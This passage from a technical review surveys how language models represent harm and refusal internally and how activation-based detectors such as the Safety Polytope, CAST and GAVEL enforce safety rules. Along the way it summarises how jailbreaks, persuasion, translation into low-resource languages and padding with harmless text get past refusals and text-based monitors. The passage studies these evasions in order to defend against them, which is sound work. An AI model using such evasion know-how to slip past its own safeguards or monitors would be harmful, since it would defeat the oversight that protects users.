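Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusal responds to a simple harm signal. Swapping the harm direction alone gave a transfer of 0.33, a third of the full effect. This is slightly more than swapping all 16 moral directions together, which is possible because the harm direction lies partly outside the moral subspace. Even if the harm direction and the moral subspace didn't overlap and their effects added up, they would account for only 57% of the full effect. The rest is unexplained, so the evidence that refusal makes little use of the moral subspace is stronger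 than the evidence that it depends on harm alone.

The numbers are also uncertain. The test used 42 pairs for refusal, 23 from an original run and 19 from a replication, and the 95% confidence interval for the final refusal figure runs from 0.13 to 0.41. In a related comparison, moral judgement exceeded refusal by 0.21, but the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that it would take about 140 pairs to settle the question. OLMo-3 is also an unusual model to test because it refused only about 17% of the worst requests on a scale that runs from planning a household budget to laundering money. The test measures changes in an internal score, which do not necessarily change the reply.

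Other models gave different results. Llama 3.1 8B appears to settle on a refusal before layer 16, the layer used in the main OLMo-3 test, so Reblitz-Richardson compared the two models at layer 12. Llama's transfer was 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for moral judgement. Swapping only the harm direction gave 0.59 for refusal, so Llama's refusal seems to draw on moral content broadly. At the same layer, OLMo-3 scored 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement. The two models still differ, but OLMo-3's gap between refusal and judgement is far smaller at layer 12 than in the table.

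Qwen2.5 7B falls between them. Its refusal transfer of 0.54 exceeded the 0.38 from the harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether refusal draws on less moral content than judgement does. The evidence for gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, is only correlational. While the model reasons, its refusal direction has a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace.

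### The same request in different languages

Translation is another way to separate harm from refusal, because translating a request can change whether the model refuses it without changing how harmful it is. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful prompts from English into 13 other languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of them in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

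These differences did not come from the refusal direction itself. The directions computed in different languages were nearly parallel, and adding the English one to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

The researchers blame poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group and approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart. In Llama, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. However, it was 0.32 for Yoruba, where Llama complied with most harmful prompts, so this measure can't explain why German is so much safer than Yoruba. They also measured separation at the layer where they found the refusal direction, and they note that recognition of harm happens earlier.

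*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) examined that earlier stage in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model built for English and the major Indian languages, using 100 pairs of malicious and benign prompts in six languages. At layer 11, the harm direction computed in English had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with those computed in Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The change in activations that accompanies a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, and it grew large only towards the end of the network.

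Even so, the harm direction could cause refusals. When the researchers added it once, its effect on the words of a refusal faded within about two layers. When they added it at every token the model wrote, the model refused 65% of the malicious prompts it had previously answered, but only 4% of the benign ones. With a random direction of the same size, it refused about 13% of the malicious prompts. This selectivity is very different from what Joad and colleagues found when they steered along refusal directions, although the models and steering strengths also differed.

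The difference between harmful and harmless prompts was much larger in English, with a length of 37.4, than in the other languages, where it was 22 to 25. Kompella and Mahajan therefore slightly overstate their result when they conclude that uneven refusal across languages is not a failure to detect harm. The gap in length helps reconcile their result with the language study by Wang and colleagues. The harm direction is the same in each language, but the signal along it can be weaker in some.

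Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its 128 "experts", small networks that specialise during training. At layer 11, five to seven of the ten experts most closely tied to harm in English were also among the top ten for each Indian language. By the last layer, at most two were. The model could therefore recognise harm in one language but fail to refuse, while still refusing in others. Kompella and Mahajan found the same loss of overlap in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated model that complied with 28% of harmful prompts in Indian languages and 7% in English.

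### Rules that use what the refusal ignores

A rule over activations can test for harm directly, without relying on the refusal direction, and act on the result even when the model is about to comply. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activation at the last instruction token is nearer the harmful or the harmless cluster. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text. On requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 3 was right 17.8% of the time. Latent Guard was also good at recognising harmless requests that a model had wrongly refused, so such a rule could reduce over-refusal.

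The harm signal was also more robust than the refusal. When the researchers trained models to accept harmful instructions, the activations at the last instruction token changed little. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* finds a similar pattern under jailbreaks. Activity in earlier layers and tokens that normally leads to a refusal often persists after an attack suppresses the final signal, and a detector that examines a range of layers can pick it up.

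The choice of labels and token position strongly affects what a probe detects. A probe trained to separate requests the model refused from requests it answered will learn to predict refusal, including the cases where the model wrongly refused or wrongly answered. A probe trained on accurate harm labels may still do badly at the last token of the prompt, where probes are usually applied, because activations there mostly reflect what the model is about to do.

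Checking only the prompt isn't enough either, because some jailbreaks also weaken the harm signal there. Chua and colleagues found that in those cases, signs of harm appear in the activations once the model starts to write the harmful answer. In five model families, they found separate directions for harm and refusal during writing. They then trained models to activate both directions together on harmful requests, in the prompt and in the answer. Average attack success fell to less than a quarter of its previous level in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which supports the idea that the jailbreaks had worked partly because recognizing harm was not linked to refusing.

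As the tests with written rules suggested, a detector can find only what the model has worked out by the time of the check. *SEAM* (2026) gave web-browsing agents tasks in which a fact about a person made an ordinary action harmful. Just before confirming the action, the agents said they should stop in 29 to 45% of the harmful tasks when the fact was on the current page, but in only 2 to 14% when they had read it in an email several screens earlier. The experiment examined the agents' answers, not their activations, but a probe at confirmation might face the same problem.

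## How can safety constraints be learned as a region of activation space?

A single direction gives only one boundary between safe and unsafe activations. Safety policies usually cover many unrelated harms, such as fraud, self-harm and leaked medical records, which may not all shift activations in the same direction. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen et al.) introduces the Safety Polytope (SaP), which uses several boundaries at once. SaP learns these boundaries from examples labelled only as safe or unsafe, so the type of harm doesn't need to be labelled.

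### Safety as a set of limits

The idea comes from constrained decision processes, which are used in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from reward. In a constrained decision process, an agent chooses actions to maximize its reward while keeping each of one or more costs within a limit on average. For example, a delivery robot might have to be quick while keeping its expected number of collisions below a limit. For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the costs would represent harms such as inciting violence.

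Nobody can list the cost of every token in every context, so the system has to learn the constraints from examples. Chen and colleagues build on a 2024 result by Lindner and others, which assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of features of the agent's behaviour. If two ways of behaving both stay within the budget, any mixture of them does too, because its cost is a weighted average of theirs. All mixtures of known safe behaviours are therefore safe, and together they form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents.

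This result applies to activations only by analogy. It concerns averages over everything an agent does, while SaP applies the same shape to the activation from a single text. An agent can mix two safe behaviours by tossing a coin and following one of them, but the midpoint between two safe activations may not correspond to any text. Chen and colleagues also appeal to the linear representation hypothesis, under which a concept is a direction in activation space, so a limit on that concept is a flat boundary.

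### A region with flat sides

Each side of the region, called a facet, is one constraint:

φ_k · f ≤ ξ_k

Here f is a list of features computed from the activation, φ_k is the list of weights for facet k, and ξ_k is the limit. The points that satisfy one constraint form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The safe region is where all the half-spaces overlap, so an activation that breaks any one constraint is unsafe.

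The toy model had one constraint, with weights (4, 2) and a limit of 22. Suppose a new unsafe request, G, asks for a stranger's home address and has activation (−1, 3). It scores 4×(−1) + 2×3 = 2, lower than the score of every safe request, so the detector lets it through. No other straight line would work either. Safe request C, at (3, 3), lies halfway between G and unsafe request F, at (7, 3), so any line with F and G on the same side also has C on that side. Adding a second facet with weights (−4, 2) and a limit of 5 solves the problem.

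| Request | Activation | Facet 1 (limit 22) | Facet 2 (limit 5) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe A | (1, 2) | 8 | 0 | Inside |
| Safe B | (2, 1) | 10 | −6 | Inside |
| Safe C | (3, 3) | 18 | −6 | Inside |
| Unsafe D | (5, 4) | 28 | −12 | Breaks facet 1 |
| Unsafe E | (6, 5) | 34 | −14 | Breaks facet 1 |
| Unsafe F | (7, 3) | 34 | −22 | Breaks facet 1 |
| Unsafe G | (−1, 3) | 2 | 10 | Breaks facet 2 |

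### Learning the facets from two labels

In SaP, a concept encoder first turns the activation into features by multiplying it by a learned matrix and replacing every negative result with zero. For Llama 2 7B, this turns 4,096 numbers into 16,384. One number in an activation often responds to several unrelated concepts, and having more features makes it easier to separate them during training.

Computing the exact polytope around the safe examples is hopeless at this scale. The standard algorithm's running time grows as the number of examples raised to half the number of dimensions, which for 4,096 dimensions means the 2,048th power. Chen and colleagues instead adapt a 2014 method, the Convex Polytope Machine, which starts with rough facets and adjusts them gradually to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly they classify the examples. A safe example adds

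Σ_k [κ + φ_k · f − ξ_k]₊

to the loss, and an unsafe example adds

[κ − φ_z · f + ξ_z]₊

The brackets with a plus sign mean "this number if it is positive, otherwise zero", which makes this a hinge loss. The margin κ is how far an example should be from the boundary. A safe example has to satisfy every facet by that margin, so its loss is summed over all k, while an unsafe example has to break only the facet z that the algorithm assigned it to.

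With a margin of 5 in the toy model, safe request C is too close to facet 1, because its score of 18 is 4 below the limit of 22. C adds 5 + 18 − 22 = 1 to the loss, so training would move the boundary slightly away from it. Request G, assigned to facet 2, adds 5 − 10 + 5 = 0. If the algorithm had assigned G to facet 1, G would add 5 − 2 + 22 = 25, and training would pull facet 1 towards G, which could leave safe requests outside the safe region.

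How unsafe examples are assigned to facets therefore matters a lot. The algorithm first assigns each unsafe example to the facet it violates most. If too few facets get most of the examples, the algorithm picks examples at random and tries moving each to another facet that the example also violates. It keeps the moves that spread the examples more evenly.

Two further terms penalise large facet weights and large features. The second, the sparsity term, pushes most features towards zero, so that a few describe each example. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same all-or-at-least-one loss with curved boundaries instead of flat ones.

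The paper also bounds the number of examples needed to learn such a polytope, assuming that a polytope can separate safe from unsafe examples perfectly. The bound grows slightly faster than the number of facets and doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so it could be useful for high-dimensional activations. However, the assumption may not hold in practice, since SaP's accuracy on mixed harms is far from perfect.

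### What the facets respond to

To find out what the facets had learned, Chen and colleagues used *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 333,963 labelled question-answer pairs covering 14 categories of harm, including privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. Annotators judged each question and answer together, so a dangerous question with a responsible answer can count as safe. A pair is safe only if it raises no risk in any of the 14 categories, just as a point is inside the polytope only if it satisfies every facet's constraint, so the dataset suits SaP.

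Chen and colleagues trained 50 facets using only the safe and unsafe labels. They measured the mutual information between each facet's score and each category, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Without the concept encoder, a single facet often tracked many categories. Facet 36, for example, scored above 0.93 out of 1 for eight categories. With the encoder, each facet tended to track fewer categories.

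These scores are relative because the researchers divided each category's values by its highest value. Every category therefore has a facet with a score of 1, even if that facet carries little information about it. Mutual information also ignores direction, so a facet that scores unusually low on a category can get as high a value as one that scores unusually high. The categories also overlap. Ji and colleagues found a correlation of 0.408 between discrimination and hate speech, so one facet could reasonably track both.

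In a second test, Chen and colleagues hid particular words in examples from the child abuse category and measured how much each facet's response changed, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions. Facet 7 responded most to words about kidnapping (0.366) and facet 26 to words about bullying (1.404). Facet 22 responded mainly to sexual content (0.733) and less to other terms for abuse (0.114). In the terrorism category, some facets responded to one concept and others to several.

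The masking test is better evidence than the correlations because it shows that the words themselves affect the facet. But it doesn't show whether the facet detects harm or only a topic. A facet that reacts to every mention of kidnapping, including those in news reports or advice to parents, would pass just as easily.

### How many constraints are needed?

Adding facets improved SaP's results up to a point. In jailbreak tests, the attack success rate on Llama 2 fell below 0.1% with 20 facets, while Ministral 8B and Qwen2 1.5B kept improving up to about 30. Classification on BeaverTails, with a separate polytope for each category, also improved up to about 30 facets. Ministral's average accuracy on this task rose from 76.8% with one facet to 82.5% with 40.

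Many facets remained inactive, meaning that examples in the training data rarely broke them. Chen and colleagues suspect that the design of the loss is responsible. The assignment step may also contribute, because it stops spreading examples across facets once their entropy, a measure of evenness, reaches half its maximum. With 50 facets, splitting the examples evenly among only eight would meet that target.

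When Chen and colleagues trained on all 14 categories together, a single facet did nearly as well as the full polytope, and an ordinary neural network of similar size did slightly better than both.

| Accuracy on all categories | One facet | Full SaP | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 81.2% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 80.2% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 79.5% | 80.3% | 83.1% |

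The single facet also has the encoder, which can bend the space so that one flat boundary suffices, so it isn't a plain linear probe. Some of the larger gains over one facet in single categories occurred because the one-facet run had failed. On animal abuse, for example, one facet on Ministral scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing. The category results also call for some caution because the final figures for Llama 2 and Ministral, including the reported spread, are identical in eight of the 14 categories. That is very unlikely for two different models and may be a copying error.

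Other work also suggests that a few directions may be enough. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for each narrow type of harm, such as employment scams or weapons. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the probes' weights. But when they removed each probe's direction from the activations, a newly trained probe was also highly accurate. One boundary can therefore be enough to detect these harms, even though the information is also present along other directions.

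The training setup may exaggerate the similarity between harms. Each probe was trained on ten harmful prompts and ten everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. All 55 probes could therefore share a direction that partly encodes how a prompt differs from an Alpaca instruction.

### Sparse autoencoders and two planes per category

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained a separate set of constraints for each BeaverTails category. With random starting positions on Qwen2 1.5B, the best number of planes ranged from 5 to 25. Many of the planes were redundant. For discrimination and violence, additional planes mostly duplicated existing ones, and accuracy stayed flat.

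Their remedy was to replace SaP's encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activation with a few features from a long list. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of features z, most of them zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from z. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the usual training loss as

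‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z)

Each column of D is the direction for one feature, and b is a constant. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation, and Ω(z) penalises active features, with strength set by λ. A sparse autoencoder has to keep enough information to rebuild the activation, but SaP has no decoder, so its encoder can discard anything that doesn't help to separate safe from unsafe examples.

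Uehara and colleagues first trained the autoencoder, then grouped each category's unsafe examples into clusters. They used the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters and started with one plane facing each cluster. They then trained the planes and the autoencoder together on the safety labels.

They report that two planes were best for 12 of the 14 categories on the instruction-trained Qwen3.5 9B, mostly with 96 to 99% accuracy. Sexual content has no result for that model, so the count should be 12 of 13. The exception, unethical behaviour, needed three planes. On the version without instruction training, two planes were again best for 12 categories, but accuracy fell as low as 80.6%.

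Uehara and colleagues say that two well-aimed planes can separate safe from unsafe because the autoencoder arranges the features to make this possible. Their layer comparison casts doubt on this explanation. Without the autoencoder, two planes with random starting positions and no clustering averaged 97.2% across categories, compared with about 97% with the autoencoder at the same layer of the same model. Two planes therefore seem to suffice on Qwen3.5 9B with or without the autoencoder.

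The choice of two planes is also partly a result of the method, because the silhouette score needs at least two clusters to compare. The paper reports no results for a single plane. On the smaller Qwen2 1.5B, the method selected two planes for 10 of 14 categories, but this simplification reduced accuracy. The average was 86.8%, compared with 88.4% for the best random starts, and accuracy for child abuse fell from 93.1% with five planes to 83.3% with two.

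Other tests give little reason to expect better detection from sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on autoencoder features with standard probes on 113 datasets and found that adding the autoencoder probes to the available methods didn't improve results overall. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent and found that no single feature could fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did worse than an ordinary linear probe on new data. These autoencoders learned their features without safety labels, whereas Uehara and colleagues kept adjusting theirs using the labels, so the classification task partly shaped the features they found.

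The autoencoder did help Smith and colleagues discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in brackets, which a probe could have learned to detect instead of harm.

### Cones in place of planes

A flat boundary flags everything beyond it, however far to the side. If the unsafe examples of a category cluster around one direction, a cone may fit them more closely. Uehara and colleagues give each cone an axis φ̂ (a direction of length 1), a tip a = ξφ̂ and an opening angle α, measured from the axis to the edge. The score of a feature list z is

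s(z) = (z − a) · φ̂ − ‖z − a‖ cos α

The first term is how far z lies beyond the tip along the axis, and ‖z − a‖ is its full distance from the tip. The detector flags z when the score is positive, which means z lies inside the cone. The safe region is everything outside all the cones.

For example, take a cone with its axis along (1, 0), its tip at (4, 0) and an angle of 45°. The point (6, 1) is 2 units beyond the tip along the axis and about 2.24 units from the tip overall, so its score is 2 − 2.24 × cos 45° ≈ 0.4, and the detector flags it. The point (6, 4) is also 2 units beyond the tip along the axis but about 4.47 units from the tip overall, so it scores about −1.2 and counts as safe. A flat boundary through the tip, perpendicular to the axis, would flag both points. If the angle is 90°, the cosine is zero and the cone becomes that flat boundary.

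Cones are harder to train. If the axis points the wrong way, training widens the cone to catch more unsafe examples, and a wide cone provides little information for correcting the axis. Uehara and colleagues fixed this by training the axis first, then the angle, then both together, which kept accuracy at 93% or above in every category. With a simpler schedule, accuracy for drug abuse fell to 53.5% on the base version of Qwen3.5 9B.

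Cones had little benefit over planes. On the instruction-trained model, they did better in five categories, worse in five and the same in two. The biggest difference was for child abuse, where accuracy rose from 95.7% with planes to 97.4% with cones. Most cones ended up with angles between 70° and 90°, which made them nearly flat.

With one set of 36 constraints for all categories, cones scored 95.6% and planes 94.0%. Uehara and colleagues attribute the gap to scaling. The cone method sets every axis to the same length, while the planes' weights varied in length by a factor of more than three. The comparison therefore doesn't show that cones are a better shape than planes.

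### Which layers work, and on what data

Uehara and colleagues also compared layers, using two randomly initialized planes per category. On Qwen2 1.5B, accuracy rose from 81.2% at layer 4 to 89.0% at layer 28, the last layer. On the instruction-trained Qwen3.5 9B, it rose less steadily, from 91.0% at layer 4 to 98.5% at layer 30 of 32. Accuracy showed no trend across layers in the version without instruction training, and the researchers infer that instruction training moves safety information towards later layers.

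That version scored 95.6% at layer 4, higher than both the instruction-trained model at the same layer and its 94.2% at the last layer. Such high accuracy at an early layer suggests that telltale words are enough to identify many of the unsafe examples, as they seemed to be for OLMo early in its training.

Apart from a small moderation test, the study measures only classification within BeaverTails, in English, with no jailbreaks or new kinds of harm. Even within that dataset, the scores may be too high. The combined experiment used 297,784 examples, but BeaverTails has only 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, most of them repeated because several annotators labelled them. The paper doesn't mention keeping all copies of a pair on the same side of the train-test split. Unless the researchers did this, many test examples also appeared in training. An accuracy of 95.6% is also surprising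 when the annotators agreed on whether a pair was safe only 81.68% of the time.

The moderation test used 482 prompts on Qwen2 1.5B. Adding the polytope raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1%, but lowered the share of helpful prompts allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%. Its main advantage was speed, since each check took 0.18 milliseconds, compared with about 59 milliseconds for a separate guard model from Nvidia.

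### Is a named facet a rule?

A facet with an action attached is formally a rule, since a program can check whether φ_k · f exceeds ξ_k and respond. A rule in a company's policy also has a text, written beforehand, that people can use to decide whether the check gave the right result. With SaP, researchers look for a name for the boundary only after it has been learned.

Names found in this way can be misleading. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which annotators looked for a common pattern in the sentences that scored highest along a direction. They found one in 80% of sets for the model's own coordinates and 82% of sets for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences. A convincing pattern therefore doesn't show that the model uses a direction to represent anything specific.

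A feature's name can also fit the examples and still be wrong about which other inputs activate the feature. In *DECODE* (2026), one feature responded to words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not to "state", which had its own feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature with the automatic label "references to coffee" that actually responded to the fragment "coff". The harm probes that Shah and colleagues trained had similar problems. At one layer, the highest-scoring words for weapons included "the", "Halifax" and "Fairfield".

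Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that activate the feature. A label has stronger support if it can be used to predict how the feature responds to new examples, including difficult cases chosen to try to prove the label wrong. For facet 7, this would mean testing harmless texts about kidnapping and harmful ones that avoid the usual words. The masking test includes neither, so "kidnapping" is only a reasonable guess at what the facet detects.

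The uncertainty matters when someone wants to change the policy. Suppose a news organisation wants its chatbot to discuss kidnapping cases. It could raise the limit on facet 7, but other facets might still flag the same conversations, and facet 7 might have been the only one that detected some other harm. The organisation would have to test the whole system again to find out. Adding a prohibition is no easier, since it may require new labelled examples and retraining.

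Training separate constraints for each category, as Uehara and colleagues did, avoids some of the guesswork. We know from the start that a detector trained on privacy violations is meant to detect them, although its two planes still have no individual meaning. The BeaverTails annotators worked from written definitions of the 14 categories, but the training uses only their verdicts. If an annotator misapplied a definition, the constraint learns the mistake, and its weights don't show which definition the annotator had in mind.

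## How can a written policy become logical rules over activations?

The facets of a safety polytope are named only after training, if at all. A company with a written policy instead starts with the words, such as "no legal advice" or "no phishing", and needs a condition on activations that matches them. One approach is to build a detector for each idea in the policy and combine the detectors' outputs with AND, OR and NOT.

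### Conditional steering

Lee and colleagues took the first step in 2024 with conditional activation steering (CAST), which enforces rules such as "if the input is about hate speech or adult content, refuse". CAST uses a direction called the condition vector to determine whether to add the refusal direction.

To find a condition vector for harmfulness, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 kinds of harm, and paired each with an everyday instruction from the Alpaca dataset. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and took the first principal component as the condition vector c.

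At the check, CAST takes the part of the activation h that lies along c and computes the cosine of the angle between h and that part. Apart from a squashing function that Lee and colleagues add in practice, this comes to

similarity = |h · c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The similarity therefore ignores how long the activation is. In the toy model, safe request B at (2, 1) and the flagged request at (6, 3) both point exactly along (4, 2), so both have a similarity of 1, although they scored 10 and 30 on the linear probe. The similarity also ignores which way the activation points along the line, so a high value need not mean harm. An automatic search picks the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that triggers the rule. In Hermes 2 Pro, an open model that refused few harmful prompts, the search chose to trigger a refusal when the similarity at layer 7 was below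 0.048.

Lee and colleagues tested the rule on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new Alpaca instructions.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before → after | Harmless prompts refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |

Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained to refuse, declined 76.2% of the same harmful prompts. CAST's low over-refusal is less impressive because the harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, the same dataset as the harmless training examples. Few Alpaca instructions sound dangerous, so the test doesn't show how CAST would respond to the question about killing a Python process.

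They also built compound rules from five conditions: hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health questions and crime planning. One rule used OR to make the model refuse both hate speech and legal opinions. Another used NOT to make it refuse everything except health questions, which might suit a medical chatbot. Rules with NOT also made the model refuse topics absent from training, such as gambling and malware, but they worked less well when the permitted topic was close in meaning to the forbidden ones. Rules that added some refusals while removing others could interfere with each other.

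CAST's conditions are broad topics or kinds of request, which are too coarse for many policies. A romance scam, for example, can consist of compliments, a request to download an app and a question about payment, each harmless alone.

### Cognitive elements

GAVEL, which Rozenfeld and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, builds its rules from smaller parts. The idea comes from computer security, where defenders share files of rules for recognising attacks. In GAVEL the parts are called cognitive elements, and each is something a model may be doing or discussing as it writes a token. There are 23 of them:

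- seven instructions to the user, such as to click, buy or send something
- three tasks, such as creating content or building trust
- six behaviours, such as making a threat or pretending to be human
- seven topics, such as taxation or payment tools

To collect activations for an element, Rozenfeld and colleagues start with 300 short texts, each meant to show only that element. One text for threats is "You will regret this unless you pay me." When they ran such texts through the model, the activations often matched the element poorly. They therefore ask the model to think about the element, such as making threats, while it revises each text, and they record activations for the tokens it writes in reply.

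GAVEL reads attention outputs, a part of each layer's computation that brings in information from earlier tokens. Detectors that used attention outputs caught 95.5% of misuse on average, compared with 82.3% for detectors that used numbers from the layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. For each token, GAVEL joins the attention outputs from a run of middle and later layers into one list of numbers.

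A small recurrent network, which reads a sequence in order, turns these lists into a separate probability for each element. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so one token can show several elements. This happened in 54% of the malicious dialogues GAVEL detected, even though each training text isolates one element.

GAVEL then keeps a presence vector, a list of 23 zeros and ones. An element's entry becomes 1 when its probability passes a threshold and, in these experiments, usually stays 1 for the rest of the conversation. Each rule is a Boolean formula over the list, paired with an action.

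### The phishing rule, token by token

Phishing messages trick people into opening a malicious link or giving away private information. GAVEL's rule for them is

c8 ∧ (c2 ∨ c6 ∨ c20)

where ∧ means AND and ∨ means OR. The elements are creating content (c8), telling someone to click or enter something (c2), telling someone to provide something (c6) and personal information (c20).

Suppose a user asks for a text message that appears to come from a bank, and the model begins "Dear customer, please click". In the table, each word is one token, the probabilities are invented, and every element has a threshold of 0.5.

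| Token | c8 | c2 | c6 | c20 | Elements seen so far | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dear | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | c8 | False |
| customer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | c8 | False |
| please | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | c8 | False |
| click | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | c8, c2 | True |

At "click", the probability of creating content has dropped to 0.4, but the presence vector still holds c8 from the earlier tokens. The formula becomes 1 AND (1 OR 0 OR 0), which is true. If the action is to stop the model, the message ends before the link.

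An operator who wants to adjust the sensitivity of a rule needs a score that isn't just true or false. For a rule that joins k elements with AND, Rozenfeld and colleagues use the geometric mean of their probabilities:

S = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k)^(1/k)

Two elements at 0.9 give a score of 0.9. If one drops to 0.01, the score falls to about 0.09, so strong evidence for one element can't make up for the absence of another.

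Because the rule keeps a memory of earlier events, it can match harmless conversations. A user might ask for a birthday poem and, much later, for help with a password. If the model replies "click on Settings", it has created content and told someone to click, so the formula is true even though the two events are unrelated. An ordinary newsletter with a registration link would also satisfy the formula. The formula has no term for deception, which is what makes a message phishing.

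### How well the rules detected misuse

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse, mainly on Mistral 7B. The nine kinds were phishing, attacks on databases, delusional conversations, anti-LGBTQ content, election propaganda, racism and three types of scam. For each, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse dialogues and 500 harmless ones on a closely related subject. The harmless dialogues for racism, for example, included questions about the history and culture of ethnic groups. The researchers used 50 of the misuse dialogues in each category to set thresholds.

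The table gives averages over the nine categories. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of misuse dialogues a detector flagged and the share of harmless dialogues it did not flag.

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | Activations | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Classifier trained on the nine categories | Activations | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
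| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Text | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Moderation service (OpenAI) | Text | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| CAST's condition test | Activations | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Perspective (Google) | Text | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| JBShield, a jailbreak detector | Activations | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.01 |

The most informative comparison is with the classifier in the second row, because it also read attention outputs but learned each misuse category as a whole. GAVEL and the classifier ranked dialogues almost equally well, but GAVEL raised fewer false alarms. Over half of the classifier's false alarms came from phishing, where it flagged 35% of the harmless dialogues.

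Some of the other scores look too low. On tax scams, CAST's AUROC was 0.08, so it ranked harmless dialogues above harmful ones in 92% of pairs. Reversing the comparison would have given 0.92, and CAST's original search chooses the direction of comparison for this reason. JBShield's AUROC of 0.01 on romance scams fits the same pattern. This suggests that part of the gap comes from how the researchers adapted these methods to long dialogues. Llama Guard's figures on delusional conversations are inconsistent with each other. A balanced accuracy of 0.86 with 1% false positives implies that it caught about 73% of the misuse, which would require an AUROC of at least 0.7, but the reported AUROC is 0.62.

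The researchers also asked GPT-4 to judge the text of the dialogues, and it did about as well as GAVEL on plain violations. When they padded the harmful content with unrelated harmless text, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% for delusional conversations and to zero for tax scams, while GAVEL caught at least 86% in every category.

Rozenfeld and colleagues credit this robustness to reading activations instead of text. The presence vector probably helps too, because none of the nine rules uses NOT, so once a rule is true, adding harmless text can't make it false. A text classifier that checked one sentence at a time and stored the results might also resist padding. When the attackers instead asked the model to write in ways that avoid detection, GAVEL caught 71% of tax scams and GPT-4 caught 91%.

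GAVEL also worked in other languages, although all its element texts were in English. In four categories, it caught 95 to 97% of misuse in Spanish and 86 to 98% in Mandarin, with at most 2% false positives. It added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds Mistral took per token, an increase of less than 1%.

### What counts as a false alarm

GPT-4.1 wrote both the element texts and the test dialogues, so GAVEL may have partly learned how GPT-4.1 writes a threat or a compliment. Rozenfeld and colleagues also chose the elements with these nine kinds of misuse in mind, and real scammers may follow scripts that contain none of those elements.

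On conversations from other sources, GAVEL no longer raised fewer false alarms than the classifier trained on whole categories. It flagged 8.8% of harmless conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of exchanges with an assistant, while the classifier flagged about 3%. On DialogueSum, a collection of everyday dialogues, GAVEL flagged 0.8%. Four of the nine rules require the model to create content, and UltraChat contains many requests for writing, which may explain the difference. With a false alarm in one of every eleven conversations, it would be impractical for most products to stop the model at every alarm.

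GAVEL's near-zero false positive rate on related dialogues depends on the experiment. In the main table, the rate is zero for both online-shopping scams and racism, but in the comparison of attention outputs with feed-forward activations, it is 14% for online-shopping scams and 9% for racism.

Rozenfeld and colleagues also built a tool that uses language models to write elements and rules from a policy description. On outside datasets, the rules it produced caught 76% of phishing guidance and over 90% of political risk and hate speech. Those results don't include false positive rates, so it is hard to judge the rules' precision.

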